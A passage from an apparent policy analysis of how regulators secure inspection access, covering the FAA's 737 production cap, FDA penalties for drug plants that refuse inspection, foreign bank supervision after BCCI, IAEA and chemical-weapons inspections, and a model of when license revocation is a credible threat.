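The cap became more important as Boeing recovered. The FAA raised it to 42 in October 2025 and allowed 47 in May 2026. Before the second increase, Boeing tested its production system at the higher rate, and FAA inspectors reviewed its lines. Boeing's *737 ‘off and rolling’ toward higher production rate, CEO says* (2026) attributes the approval to a successful final review and quotes chief executive Kelly Ortberg as saying that all the key measures were very positive.

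The cap gave Boeing a reason to welcome inspections, which companies normally lack. Boeing could not increase production until inspectors had finished their reviews, so delay became expensive for Boeing instead of the FAA. Ortberg has since said that under its current safety and quality processes, the company cannot build 57 airplanes a month at Renton, a rate it once hoped to reach there.

The cap's effect is hard to separate from that of the extra inspectors, the new management and the publicity. But the FAA already had access and the power to fine Boeing before 2024, and those had not been enough. The cap was the main new source of financial pressure under the agency's control.

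A regulator can also become too eager to lift a cap. Bryan Bedford, Whitaker's successor, said in May 2026 that "it's important for the country that Boeing is successful" and predicted further increases within months, according to the Miami Herald (2026). When the head of the FAA forecasts approvals before the reviews are complete, it is harder for inspectors to refuse them.

The agency has kept some control, however. In November 2026 it added the 737 to the production certificate for Boeing's plant in Everett, Washington, which has a new assembly line. *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reported that Boeing still had to get through an FAA audit before it could deliver airplanes from that line or speed up production. By then, slow wing production had also delayed Boeing's move to 47 airplanes a month, according to Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to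 Stabilize 737 MAX*. The company was aiming for 52 a month in 2027, according to CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027*.

### Returning final certification to Boeing

In August 2023, five months before the blowout, FAA officials had first proposed letting Boeing certify its own airplanes again. The official who drafted the request said quality was steadily improving. The inspector general analyzed the same data and found that the average number of problems per final inspection of a 737 had instead risen by nearly three since December 2020. The FAA could not produce any criteria for the decision, so the inspector general recommended that it write specific, measurable ones.

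The FAA was more careful the second time. From September 29, 2025, it and Boeing issued certificates for some airplanes in alternating weeks, which let the agency compare what each group of inspectors found (FAA, 2025). After reviewing eight months of data, the FAA judged the results comparable, and Boeing resumed issuing certificates for all 737 MAX and 787 airplanes on July 20, 2026 (FAA, 2026).

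The comparison was a much better basis for the decision than one official's impression. But Boeing's unit knew the FAA was comparing results, so the data cannot show how the unit will behave once the comparison ends. The FAA argues that its inspectors can now spend more time on earlier stages of assembly. The door plug blowout supports that argument, since a government inspection at the end of assembly had not prevented it.

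It is unclear whether more inspectors are now watching assembly. The July announcement gave no numbers, and Whitaker's figures from September 2024 appear to be the latest public count by plant. The inspectors' salaries depend on money from Congress, but Fortune (2025) reported that inspectors at Boeing kept working through the government shutdown that began in October 2025.

### Writing a growth limit into a license

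A drafter can copy the supplier clause in 21.140 almost unchanged, but should add the nuclear rule's terms on prompt and unannounced entry. The inspector general's findings also support requiring visits on every shift and a record of everything inspectors have checked, including what passed. If company employees do some of the checking, the agency should be able to take the work back immediately and should publish the conditions for returning it to them.

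The FAA had to improvise its production cap. A statute could instead authorize the regulator to freeze a licensee's expansion when it finds serious violations or when the company obstructs inspectors. The statute should define what counts as expansion, list the evidence needed to lift the freeze, and set a deadline for the regulator's review so that delays cannot prolong the freeze indefinitely. A freeze would have little effect on a company with no plans to grow, so the regulator would still need fines and the power to restrict existing operations.

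## Penalizing refusal instead of forcing entry: drug plants

Like the cap on Boeing, the penalty Congress wrote into drug law restricts sales, and it is tied directly to inspection. If a drug maker keeps inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, out of a plant, the law treats every drug made there as adulterated. Selling those drugs is then illegal, even if nothing is wrong with them.

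The penalty matters because FDA inspectors visit drug plants rather than work at them, and many plants are in countries where a US warrant has no force. The FDA carried out 621 foreign and 444 domestic drug inspections in fiscal year 2023, according to *Drug Safety* (2024), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

### The power to inspect and the crime of refusing

Federal law requires most drug plants to register with the FDA, but the duty to admit inspectors does not depend on registration or a license. Under 21 U.S.C. 374, that duty applies to any factory, warehouse or other establishment that makes, processes, packs or holds drugs for interstate commerce. After showing credentials and giving the person in charge a written notice, an inspector may enter at reasonable times and inspect "within reasonable limits and in a reasonable manner".

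At plants that make medicines for people, inspectors may also examine records, processes and controls that bear on whether the drugs are adulterated or mislabeled. The statute excludes financial and pricing data, most sales and personnel data, and some research data. Companies may withhold these data, and the FDA accepts redactions limited to them. Since 2012 the agency has also been able to demand a drug plant's records before a visit or instead of one.

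Refusing entry, inspection or access to these records is a crime under 21 U.S.C. 331. A first offense carries up to a year in prison. Under the rule from *Colonnade*, such a penalty does not by itself entitle inspectors to break in.

Prosecution is a poor way to get an inspector into a drug plant. It takes months, the plant can keep selling in the meantime, and a manager abroad may never appear in a US court. A company with a serious fault to hide might also rather be charged with refusing an inspection than let an inspector find the fault.

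### Treating refusal as adulteration

Congress removed most of that advantage in July 2012. Under 21 U.S.C. 351(j), a drug is adulterated if the owner, operator or agent of the plant that made or held it "delays, denies, or limits an inspection, or refuses to permit entry or inspection". The FDA can therefore call a drug adulterated because of how the company treated the inspector, without the evidence it normally needs about the drug or how the plant makes it.

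Inside the United States, the government can ask a court to seize adulterated drugs or stop a company from shipping them. At the border, the FDA has more power because it can refuse a drug that merely appears to be adulterated. The importer then has to persuade the agency to release the shipment.

Congress extended the provision to medical devices in August 2017. The same law required the FDA to announce device inspections in advance unless it has a specific cause to inspect, a requirement that does not apply to drug plants.

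### What counts as delay, denial, limitation or refusal

Congress did not define these four terms and told the FDA to explain them. The current explanation is FDA's *Circumstances that Constitute Delaying, Denying, Limiting, or Refusing a Drug or Device* (2024), guidance from June 2024 that replaced a 2014 version covering only drugs. These are some of its examples:

| Term | Conduct that may make the products adulterated | Explanation the FDA may accept |
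|---|---|---|
| Delay | Leaving an inspector in a conference room for an unreasonable time without the necessary records or staff | Workers are using the records in production, and the plant hands them over as soon as practicable |
| Denial | Sending staff home and telling the inspector that the plant is not producing anything | The inspector arrived unannounced while the plant was closed for scheduled maintenance |
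| Limitation | Deleting columns from a spreadsheet, or locking it so that the FDA cannot sort the data | For limits on entry, the inspector has not completed safety training required for that area |
| Refusal | Leaving a door locked, or not answering an inspector's calls while employees are plainly at work | No specific example, though the FDA says it will consider reasonable explanations |

The categories overlap. A company that never answers the FDA's attempts to schedule a plant inspection has both delayed and refused it, so it cannot escape the penalty by staying silent.

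The FDA also accepts a delay while an inspector follows the plant's documented procedures for putting on protective clothing in sterile areas. Unlike the NRC's rule, the guidance does not compare the inspector's wait with an employee's, so a procedure designed to slow inspectors down is harder to spot.

The exception for reasonable delays comes from the guidance, not the statute. The guidance does not bind the agency or the courts, so a company with a good excuse depends on the FDA to accept it.

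### A strike that was not happening

On April 25, 2016, the FDA contacted Vikshara Trading & Investments, a drug maker in Ahmedabad, India, to arrange an inspection. According to the FDA's later warning letter, *Vikshara Trading & Investments Ltd* (2017), the company reported on June 18, nine days before the planned visit, that its workers were on strike. Two days later it said they had blocked the entrance, and the FDA canceled the inspection.

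In August the company sent copies of resignation letters and a photograph of employees blocking the gate. But the FDA obtained evidence that the plant had made many products between July 11 and August 9, while its staff were supposedly on strike.

An FDA inspector finally entered on October 18 and found the doors to some production and storage areas locked. The lights were off, so the inspector did part of the tour by flashlight, but still saw powder caked on the floor and trash around the plant. Vikshara provided none of its batch records, which document how a plant made each lot of a drug. It promised to send them within days, but the FDA had received none by the following April.

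In February 2017 the FDA placed Vikshara on two import alerts, one for poor manufacturing and one for refusing inspection. An import alert lets border staff detain a company's products without examining them. The FDA issued the warning letter on April 28, giving the company 15 working days to respond and warning that it might withhold approval of any new drug application that named the plant.

FDA's *Import Alert 66-79* (2026) now covers foreign drug plants that refuse inspection. To regain normal access to the US market, a company must show that it has resolved the refusal, and border staff should generally keep detaining its drugs until the FDA completes an inspection. The FDA can use a private auditor's report only to help decide which plant to inspect first. A company in Vikshara's position therefore cannot regain normal access until it lets the FDA inspect its plant.

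The FDA has made more unannounced inspections abroad since May 2025, according to RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists. Without notice, a plant cannot falsely claim a strike beforehand to put off an inspection, but it can still lock its doors.

### Penalized without a manufacturing fault

The FDA had other complaints about Vikshara, but it acted against Nippon Fine Chemical, a Japanese maker of drug ingredients, for obstruction alone. *FDA Warns Japanese Company for Impeding Inspection* (Mezher, 2016) reports that employees physically blocked an inspector from parts of the plant in December 2015. The company also refused to provide copies of complaint records and prevented the inspector from photographing equipment.

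According to Friedman's *Nippon Fine Chemical Co Receives Import Alert and Warning Letter for Refusal* (2016), the FDA issued an import alert on August 8, 2016, and a warning letter on September 26. Walsh and Dormer, two food and drug lawyers, objected in *Say Cheese! FDA Issues Warning Letter Based Solely on Company’s “Refusal”* (2016) that the agency had effectively shut down a plant without alleging any problem with its products. They also pointed out that no court had tested the FDA's claimed power to take photographs.

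"Shut down" is too strong, since Nippon could still sell outside the United States. The FDA also had good reason not to wait for evidence of bad manufacturing, because that evidence might have been in the blocked areas. The objection about photographs is more convincing, because Section 374 does not mention cameras and a company should not have to risk its whole US business to find out whether an inspector may use one.

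Walsh and Dormer expected foreign companies to wait a long time for relief because their plants would need another inspection. They thought it would be nearly impossible for a foreign company to have a warning letter closed in eight months, as one US company had. But in March 2017, six months after warning Nippon, the FDA wrote that the company appeared to have addressed the violations (FDA's *Nippon Fine Chemical Co., LTD* (2017)). That letter did not mention the import alert. The FDA inspected the plant again in June 2019 and November 2025, according to Global Key Solutions' *FDA Inspection 1095031*.

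### How quickly the penalty takes effect

The legal penalty is automatic in that the FDA doesn't need a judge's order or proof that the drug is dangerous for the product to count as adulterated. Stopping the product at the border takes a further decision, which can be slow.

Three Chinese cases show similar gaps. BioPharm International's *China Facility Limits FDA Inspection* (2016) reported that Beijing Taiyang barred inspectors from a warehouse. Baoying Fukang would not explain a laboratory test because it considered the procedure a trade secret, according to *Warning Letter and Import Alert for Chinese Manufacturer*. More recently, Tianjin Darentang Jingwanhong limited inspectors' access and redacted documents, Chapman reported.

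| Plant | Inspection | First import alert | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nippon Fine Chemical | December 2015 | August 2016 | 8 months |
| Beijing Taiyang | November 2015 | April 2016 | 5 months |
| Baoying Fukang | June 2016 | September 2016 | 3 months |
| Vikshara | October 2016 | February 2017 | 4 months |
| Tianjin Darentang Jingwanhong | March 2024 | August 2024 | 5 months |

All but Nippon also had manufacturing violations for the FDA to assess, which may explain part of the delay. Even so, a plant that hides a dangerous fault could ship a lot of medicine in five months. A drafter could shorten the delay by requiring a temporary stop on sales within days of a documented refusal, followed by a prompt hearing.

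Figures on refusals are incomplete. In August 2018, the FDA added six Asian drug makers to its import alert list for failing to allow inspections (Brennan, *Six Asian Firms Blocked for Refusing FDA Inspections*, 2018). The separate list for device makers had only six companies in September 2025 (FDA, *Import Alert 89-16*, 2025). These lists can't be used to calculate a refusal rate because they omit US plants and companies that the FDA has since removed.

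Some companies stay on the list for years. The FDA listed Beijing Shunxin Meihua Bio-technical in July 2014, which RAPS described as a use of the new authority, and the company was still listed in May 2026. It may have closed or found other customers. In such cases the penalty fails to get inspectors into the plant, but it still keeps the uninspected plant's drugs from US patients.

### Essential drugs and disputed refusals

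The penalty is hardest to use when patients need the drug. ProPublica identified more than 150 products that the FDA had exempted from import bans since 2013, mostly from factories in India, according to a list republished by The People's Pharmacy. The list covers import bans in general, including those for poor manufacturing, but a shortage would create the same pressure to exempt a plant that had refused an inspection.

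Exemptions can remove most of the financial pressure that an import alert puts on a company. Divi's Laboratories, an Indian drug maker, lost little money from an alert because the FDA had exempted most of its products, according to Business Standard's *USFDA lifts import alert on Divi's Vizag plant*. A manufacturer that knows its drug is hard to replace can therefore risk more in a dispute with inspectors.

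Companies and the FDA also disagree about whether a refusal happened. In January 2016 the agency listed a subsidiary of the heart-device maker Biosensors International after it failed to respond to an inspection request. *Updated Again* (Brennan, 2016) reported that five days later a spokesman said the company had not refused and the FDA would take it off the list. If the cause was a missed message, a ban on sales was harsh, though the FDA corrected it quickly.

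A company with a real legal objection can lose its US sales while it argues. A drafter could let the company put a disputed record under seal and get a ruling within, say, two working days from an official outside the inspection team. In the meantime, the company would have to give the inspector access to everything else. This would protect a company that objects to one photograph without helping one that wants to keep the whole plant closed.

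### Product, firm or responsible person

A drafter has to decide whether the penalty for refusal should fall on the product, the firm or the person responsible. A ban on the product protects the public during the dispute, and a company cannot treat it as a minor business expense. It also works abroad, as long as the company wants to sell in the regulator's market. But it has no effect on a company with no product on sale, and the regulator may be unable to ban an essential product.

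A penalty on the firm can fill those gaps. One model is the daily fine for a bank whose affiliate refuses examiners, although a rich company may prefer to pay and the fine may be hard to collect from a foreign one. Another model is the FDA's threat to withhold new approvals from Vikshara. Withholding approvals, like capping Boeing's production, restricts a company's growth without taking existing products away from users.

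Penalties on individuals suit deliberate deception, such as a false story about a strike. US drug law already holds senior managers liable for some violations they did not personally commit. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president, who was fined only $250, over rodents in a food warehouse because he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem. Personal liability is less useful against managers abroad, and without a named senior officer it may fall on an employee who was told to block the inspectors.

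The most practical design combines the three. If a company refuses entry, sales of the product should stop automatically unless it admits the inspector within a short period. If the regulator exempts an essential product from the sales stop, the company should pay a daily fine and receive no new approvals until inspectors finish their work. Prosecutors can then concentrate on people who lie to inspectors, destroy records or physically block them. The regulator can reserve revocation, the heavier penalty, for companies that still refuse.

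## Reaching foreign firms and admitting international inspectors

The FDA can stop a foreign company's pills at the border, but a foreign bank ships no goods that customs officers could hold. It can do business from an office in Miami while keeping its financial records in London or the Cayman Islands, where US examiners have no right of entry and secrecy laws may forbid employees to answer their questions. The United States therefore requires the bank to promise to provide information before it may open an office.

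In treaty inspections, the government has authority over the company, but the inspectors work for an international body with no power over private firms. At a nuclear plant, the government can use the license to require the operator to admit them. Most US chemical plants hold no comparable license, so the government needs the owner's consent or a warrant.

### A bank that no supervisor saw whole

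The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI), founded by the Pakistani banker Agha Hasan Abedi, spread itself across several countries so that no regulator supervised all of it. *The Regulators*, a chapter of the 1992 Senate report on BCCI by Senators John Kerry and Hank Brown, describes the arrangement:

| Place | What BCCI had there | Why the regulator did not supervise the whole bank |
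|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg | The charters of its holding company and a main subsidiary | Neither did any banking business in Luxembourg |
| Grand Cayman | Its other legal home | The Caymans did not regulate the banks they licensed |
| London | Its working headquarters | The Bank of England considered it a foreign bank |
| United States | Small state-licensed offices, and banks it owned secretly | The Federal Reserve had no power over the offices and did not know who owned the banks |

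BCCI also divided its accounts between two auditors. In the 1970s, John Heimann, then New York State's chief bank regulator, stopped a BCCI-backed buyer from taking over a New York bank because nobody could determine BCCI's true financial condition.

BCCI then bought US banks through nominees, who pretended the shares were their own. One of them, Ghaith Pharaon, bought control of the National Bank of Georgia in 1978. A group of Middle Eastern investors applied to take over Financial General Bankshares, a Washington banking company. At a hearing in April 1981, their lawyer Clark Clifford, a former secretary of defense, assured the Federal Reserve (the Fed) that BCCI had no role in the deal. The Fed approved it that August. Renamed First American, the company became the biggest bank in the capital, and in 1986 it bought the National Bank of Georgia.

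BCCI's loan files contained the proof of who owned First American. BCCI had lent the supposed owners about $850 million, secured by their shares, and it kept the records abroad. Examiners who visited First American and BCCI's US offices reported nothing irregular. When the Fed asked about such loans in December 1989, BCCI said that the information was confidential and that it needed the shareholders' permission to release it.

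The Bank of England could have helped, since by spring 1990 it knew from BCCI's auditors about huge losses and signs of fraud. But it was trying to keep BCCI from collapsing and withheld what it knew about the loans. According to *The Regulators*, this delayed a full US investigation by about eight months. The Fed learned of the auditors' findings in November 1990 from the Manhattan district attorney's office, and a senior examiner read the auditors' report in London the next month.

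The Fed had trouble getting records even after it opened a formal investigation in January 1991. The Bank of England had let BCCI move its headquarters and files to Abu Dhabi, whose government and ruling family had become the bank's majority shareholders. Two Fed investigators flew there in March, but officials would not let them into the files and brought selected categories of documents to their hotel suite. The documents exposed the nominees but revealed little about Abu Dhabi's own dealings with the bank. The Bank of England closed BCCI on July 5.

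Better access would not have solved everything. The Fed had plenty of clues in 1981, including implausible testimony from investors who said they did not know one another, and the OCC never passed on its suspicions about nominees. BCCI pleaded guilty to laundering drug money in January 1990, but the Fed told Kerry that it lacked the power to simply order a state-licensed foreign bank to close.

### The 1991 act

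Congress passed the Foreign Bank Supervision Enhancement Act in December 1991. Under the previous law, from 1978, a foreign bank could open a state-licensed branch without federal review, and federal regulators had no role in closing one, as GAO's *Foreign Banks* (1996) explains. The new act required foreign banks to get federal approval before entering, in addition to any state license.

The current version of the act is in the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*. A foreign bank needs the Fed's approval to establish a branch or an agency, which is similar to a branch but generally cannot take deposits. The act also covers representative offices, which look for customers but do no banking. Once the Fed has vetted a bank, Fed regulations allow a shorter notice procedure for some additional offices.

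To approve a foreign bank's branch or agency, the Fed must normally find that the bank is subject to "comprehensive supervision or regulation on a consolidated basis" by its home country. This means the home supervisor must receive enough information about the bank's worldwide operations and its dealings with affiliates to judge its finances and whether it obeys the law. The Code of Federal Regulations (2023) lists what the Fed looks for, such as worldwide financial reports and regular information on foreign offices. BCCI would have failed this test because its home regulators did not supervise the group as a whole.

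The Fed may make an exception for a bank whose home authorities are still actively working on consolidated supervision, if everything else favors approval. It may also restrict what the new office does. Without this exception, the act would shut out sound banks from countries whose regulators were improving.

The Fed also considers whether the bank has given adequate assurances that it will supply information about itself and its affiliates. After approval, US examiners must inspect each branch and agency on site as often as they would a US bank. The Fed can examine any affiliate that does business in the United States, but the act gives it no right to enter a head office abroad.

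The Fed's power to close a foreign bank's office fills the gap that BCCI exposed. After notice and a chance for a hearing, the Fed can order a foreign bank to close a state-licensed office on two main grounds. The first is that the bank lacks consolidated supervision and its home country is making no real progress toward it. The second is that the bank appears to have broken the law or engaged in unsafe banking in the United States, and keeping the office open would be against the public interest. The Fed must now also begin closure proceedings against most state-licensed offices whose parent bank is convicted of money laundering.

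If the Fed needs to act quickly, it can skip the hearing. An order must take effect within 120 days unless the Fed extends the period, and a district court can enforce it. The bank has 30 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order. If the OCC licensed the office, the Fed can only recommend that the OCC close it.

### Results in the first four years

By January 1996 the Fed had received 96 applications under the act. It had approved 45, and 28 were still under review. Applicants had withdrawn 17, and the Fed had returned the other six, five of them because of insufficient information. Approvals at first took 574 days on average, then 293 days for applications filed after the Fed simplified its procedures in March 1993. The law now gives the Fed 180 days to decide on a branch or agency, with one extension of the same length.

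GAO found that regulators examined an average of 97% of foreign banks' US branches and agencies each year from 1993 to 1995. This shows that regulators kept to the examination schedule, but not that they would have caught another BCCI, because an examiner in a US branch still cannot see a secret loan recorded only in another country.

The Fed used its power to close offices once in those years, against Japan's Daiwa Bank in 1995. A trader at Daiwa's New York branch had hidden losses of about $1.1 billion. Daiwa told Japan's finance ministry in August but did not tell the Fed until September. Unlike BCCI, Daiwa had a home regulator responsible for the whole bank, but that regulator did not alert the Fed either. Requiring home supervision ensures that some official can see a bank's worldwide business, but the host country also needs its own right to be told what that official knows.

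### When a secrecy law blocks the answer

A foreign bank may be willing to answer the Fed's questions even though its home country's law forbids it. The Fed cannot change that law, and an employee who broke it to help US examiners could be prosecuted at home. The Fed therefore makes the bank disclose the restriction before it enters the US and bear the risk if the restriction becomes a serious problem later.

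Under the Fed's first rules, which the Dallas Fed (1992) summarized, a foreign bank applying to open a US office had to describe any secrecy laws in its home country that would restrict what it could tell the Fed. The Fed could reject the application if those laws would significantly impede monitoring. The current regulation still requires the description. It also lets the Fed approve an office on the condition that the Fed may later end the bank's activities if the bank cannot provide the information needed to enforce US banking law.

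A recent approval shows how the Fed writes this condition. Banco de Credito del Peru, Peru's largest bank, wanted to turn its Florida agency into a branch that could accept wholesale deposits from US sources. The bank has an ultimate parent in Bermuda, an affiliate in the Cayman Islands, and a branch in Panama, so information about the group could fall under several countries' laws.

In the Federal Reserve's *Order Approving the Establishment of a Branch* (2026), issued on April 24, the bank commits to provide whatever information about itself and its affiliates the Fed considers necessary to enforce US banking law. If a law or a third party's rights restrict disclosure, the bank must help the Fed obtain a waiver or exemption. If restrictions on access still interfere with enforcement, the Fed may require the bank to end any of its direct or indirect activities in the United States. The bank's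 commitments count as written conditions, so the Fed can enforce them without first proving another violation.

The condition depends on whether the Fed can get the information, regardless of who is at fault if it can't. This is stricter than a penalty for refusal, because a bank could lose its US business even after doing everything its home law allowed. It is also much harder to evade. If the penalty applied only to willful refusals, a company could move its records to a country with strict secrecy laws and then truthfully say it was not free to share them.

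The Fed "may" end the bank's activities but does not have to, so it can overlook a brief legal delay or a minor missing document. That discretion also gives a large bank reason to hope for leniency. A drafter could reduce the uncertainty by requiring the regulator to stop the company from expanding if important information stays blocked for more than a set number of days, while leaving closure to the regulator's judgment.

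The Peruvian case also shows the value of the exception for countries still improving their supervision. In 2001 the Fed found only that Peru was actively working toward consolidated supervision of the bank. By 2026 Peru had passed laws to strengthen supervision, including of financial groups, and the Fed found that the bank met the full standard. The order does not let the Fed inspect in Lima, but Peru's regulator examines the bank there, along with its foreign branches and subsidiaries.

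### The Basel Committee's minimum standards

This system works only if other countries supervise their own banks properly, so regulators needed an agreement among themselves. The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from major economies, issued four standards in July 1992. The standards, which are not a treaty, bind a bank only where a country writes them into its own rules.

The first of the Basel Committee's *Minimum Standards for the Supervision of International Banking Groups* (1992) requires every international bank to have a home authority capable of supervising the whole group. That authority should be able to block corporate structures that hinder supervision. The second requires both the home and host authorities to consent before a bank opens a foreign office.

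Under the third standard, the two authorities should agree, before approving a new office, that each may gather information from its own banks' offices in the other's country, either by sending examiners or by another satisfactory method. A US regulator could then examine a US bank's office in Paris, and a French regulator could examine a French bank's office in New York. Each country has a reason to admit foreign examiners because it wants the same right for its own examiners.

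Under the fourth standard, if a bank's supervision falls short and the home authority is not working to fix it, the host should either keep the bank out or admit it under restrictions and supervise its local offices alone.

The standards were weakest on information sharing between supervisors. The committee decided that sharing still had to be settled largely case by case and asked its members only to make their best efforts, particularly when investigating documented allegations of fraud. The Bank of England's silence about BCCI had been a failure to share information. The standards also proved difficult to implement. In the Basel Committee's *The Supervision* (1996), a working group that included offshore supervisors made 29 recommendations for overcoming the obstacles. The committee now lists the 1992 standards as superseded.

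When an industry is new, there may be no competent supervisor in any other country yet. Requiring foreign companies to have one at home would then ban them all. The host country could instead admit a company whose government is building a supervisory system, or supervise the company's local business itself. The second option is safe only if the host can understand the local business without the records at headquarters, which was not possible with BCCI.

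### Admitting nuclear inspectors from abroad

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Its inspectors compare a plant's records with the material there, count fuel, and use seals and cameras to detect any movement of material between visits. The NRC and its resident inspectors, not the IAEA, judge whether the plant is safe.

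The United States already has nuclear weapons, so the main nonproliferation treaty does not require it to accept IAEA inspections. It offered to accept them anyway to answer complaints that the treaty disadvantaged only other countries' nuclear industries. The US government's agreement with the IAEA took effect in 1980, but the utilities that own reactors did not sign it.

The NRC's regulations supply the missing obligation. Under 10 CFR 50.78, anyone who holds or applies for a reactor license or construction permit must submit information about the facility when the NRC asks in writing. They must also let the IAEA verify that information and take other steps needed to carry out the agreement. 10 CFR Part 75 gives the details and also covers other NRC license holders, such as fuel factories.

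The US executive branch gives the IAEA a list of eligible facilities, and the IAEA chooses which ones to inspect. The NRC then notifies the operator, who must describe the plant, keep accounts of nuclear material in the required form, report changes and admit the inspectors. The IAEA has chosen only a small number of US facilities because it has limited reason to spend its budget checking whether a country with a nuclear arsenal is secretly making weapons material.

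If an operator turned the inspectors away, the IAEA could complain to the US government but could not fine the company. The NRC could fine it without waiting for the dispute to become diplomatic.

Part 75 also protects commercial secrets. An operator may ask the NRC not to send especially sensitive information to the IAEA. If the NRC agrees, the operator must keep the information available on site, so that inspectors can examine it without taking a copy to Vienna. This is a useful model for any record that is much more dangerous to copy than to read.

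### The national-security exclusion

The 1980 agreement covers only facilities without direct national security significance. The United States decides which facilities qualify when it draws up the list, and it can remove a facility later. A license condition cannot give the IAEA access to a site that the government has left off the list.

A second agreement, the Additional Protocol, took effect in 2009 and lets the IAEA ask for access to a wider range of places. It excludes activities of direct national security significance and the locations and information associated with them. At other sites, the government may protect sensitive information through "managed access", for example by covering equipment or keeping inspectors out of certain rooms.

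These exclusions made the agreements acceptable to a country with nuclear weapons, but they also limit what the inspections can prove. The IAEA can confirm that material at a chosen civilian plant is accounted for, but not that the United States is doing nothing elsewhere, because the government decides what to exclude from inspection. Defining an exclusion more narrowly or having an outsider review it would make inspections more informative, but a government with military secrets would be less likely to sign.

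The Additional Protocol also applies to businesses that hold no nuclear license, such as some makers of specialized equipment. The implementing law Congress passed in 2006 generally requires officials to get the owner's consent or an administrative warrant before these businesses are inspected. The law makes a narrow exception, within the limits of the Fourth Amendment, for some inspections at two hours' notice or less.

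### Canada's license conditions

Canada does not have nuclear weapons, and its agreement with the IAEA covers all its nuclear material in peaceful use. Canadian operators therefore deal with international inspectors much more regularly than American ones do, and some inspections come at short notice.

Canada's General Nuclear Safety and Control Regulations require every license holder to take all necessary measures to help Canada comply with its safeguards agreements. This wording is broad enough to cover a new type of inspection without an amendment, but it does not specify what a plant manager should do when an inspector arrives.

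The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission has filled in the details through licenses. Its reactor licenses used to require operators to give IAEA inspectors prompt access at all reasonable times, with any escorts and safety services they needed. Newer licenses typically require a safeguards program and leave the specifics to a separate regulatory document. The newer method makes requirements easier to update across the industry, but the older one put the operator's duty in a document that its managers were certain to read.

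### Chemical plants without a comparable license

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague sends international inspectors to private factories under the convention, because many ordinary products share ingredients with weapons. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in some inks and can also be turned into mustard gas.

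A US company that makes such chemicals may need environmental permits, but it generally does not hold a federal license to be in the business. Congress therefore had no existing license that it could condition on admitting OPCW inspectors. It could have created such a license, but the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 instead requires companies to report certain chemicals and sets out how officials may gain entry.

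Officials must first ask for consent, which the owner may refuse for any reason or none. If the owner refuses, what they need next depends on the kind of inspection:

| | Routine inspection | Challenge inspection |
|---|---|---|
| What prompts it | The OPCW selects a plant that has reported relevant chemicals | Another member country alleges a violation |
| Minimum notice to the government | 48 hours for some plants and 120 hours for most others | 12 hours before inspectors reach the country |
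| What officials need if the owner refuses | An administrative warrant | A criminal search warrant based on probable cause |

To get a warrant for a routine inspection, officials must give a magistrate judge a sworn statement that the treaty covers the plant and that the OPCW selected it properly, and describe what inspectors will examine. As with other administrative warrants, the judge needs no evidence of wrongdoing, and must act promptly. A company therefore gains little by refusing, unless it wants a judge to confirm the inspection's limits. Willfully blocking an inspection that the act authorizes is illegal, with civil penalties originally set at up to $25,000 a day.

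A challenge inspection is more difficult because the accusing country may have intelligence it will not share with a US court, or a suspicion too weak to amount to probable cause. A judge would then have to refuse the warrant, even though the United States had promised to allow the inspection. The treaty's drafters anticipated some of this difficulty and let a government take account of its constitutional limits on searches when it provides access. No country requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, so the warrant procedure for them was not tested in practice.

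The 1998 act also lets the president refuse any inspection that may threaten national security. The Convention contains no such right, and other countries could cite the US law to justify a similar veto. The nuclear agreements handled the same concern better, because the United States negotiated its national security exclusion with the IAEA before promising access.

### How much the license saves

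For routine visits, the practical difference between access to a reactor and access to a chemical plant can be small, since companies rarely gain by refusing and the government has two to five days to get a warrant. The license matters more when inspectors come often or at very short notice.

A license also helps before inspectors arrive. The NRC can require an operator to keep records in a form that the IAEA can check, and can refuse a permit to a company that will not cooperate. The chemical act also requires reports and records, but no official approves a plant's arrangements for inspection before it opens. Inspectors can use a warrant to enter the plant later, but they cannot recover meter readings or records that the plant should have been keeping for months.

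The constitutional questions remain even with a license. Because US officials arrange and accompany visits by foreign inspectors, a court would probably treat those visits as government searches and apply the *Burger* criteria. An industry that could not meet those criteria would need a warrant procedure like the one for chemical plants.

International inspectors also pose a risk to trade secrets, because they may have legal immunity and may come from countries with competing firms. The chemical weapons act lets companies seek damages from the US government for some losses that OPCW staff cause. Other treaty regimes could copy this, since a company is more likely to cooperate if it does not have to sue a foreign inspector or an organization that is immune from suit.

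To prepare for a possible treaty, a license could require the holder to admit both its own regulator's inspectors and any others the government designates under an international agreement. The license should limit the designated inspectors to the purposes of the agreement, require a government escort for them, and specify which records they may take off the site. Congress would then have less to change if it later approved a treaty, although it could still decide, as it did in 2006, that some visits need consent or a warrant.

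## Making the threat to revoke a license believable

Revoking the license is usually the heaviest penalty for shutting out an inspector, but officials rarely revoke a large company's license, and large companies know it. Whether the threat is believable depends largely on how much closing the company would harm everyone else.

### A simple model

Suppose a regulator revokes a license only if leaving the company running would do more harm than closing it. The harm of leaving it running is the chance of a serious accident multiplied by the damage it would cause. The harm of closing it is what the public loses when the service stops. The table applies this rule to two imaginary companies that have shut out their inspectors.

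| | Small waste-treatment firm with many competitors | Power company whose reactor a region depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a serious accident | $2 billion | $20 billion |
| Chance of one in the next year | 1% | 1% |
| Expected harm of leaving it running | $20 million | $200 million |
| Harm of closing it for a year | $5 million | $3 billion |
| What the regulator does | Revokes | Leaves it running |
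| Chance of an accident that would justify closing it | Above 0.25% | Above 15% |

An accident at the reactor would cost ten times as much, but its owner has much less reason to fear revocation. Refusing to admit inspectors may not change this. If the refusal led the regulator to estimate a 5% chance of an accident, the expected harm would rise to $1 billion, still well below the $3 billion cost of closing the reactor.

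A smaller penalty can therefore be a more effective threat. Suppose the regulator could stop the power company from expanding, at a cost of $400 million to the company and $50 million to the public. If the company would let inspectors in to end the freeze, and inspections would cut the expected harm from $200 million to $50 million, the public would avoid $150 million in expected harm at a cost of $50 million. The regulator would have good reason to impose the freeze, and the company would know it. Drafters should look for penalties like this one, which cost the company a lot but cost everyone else little.

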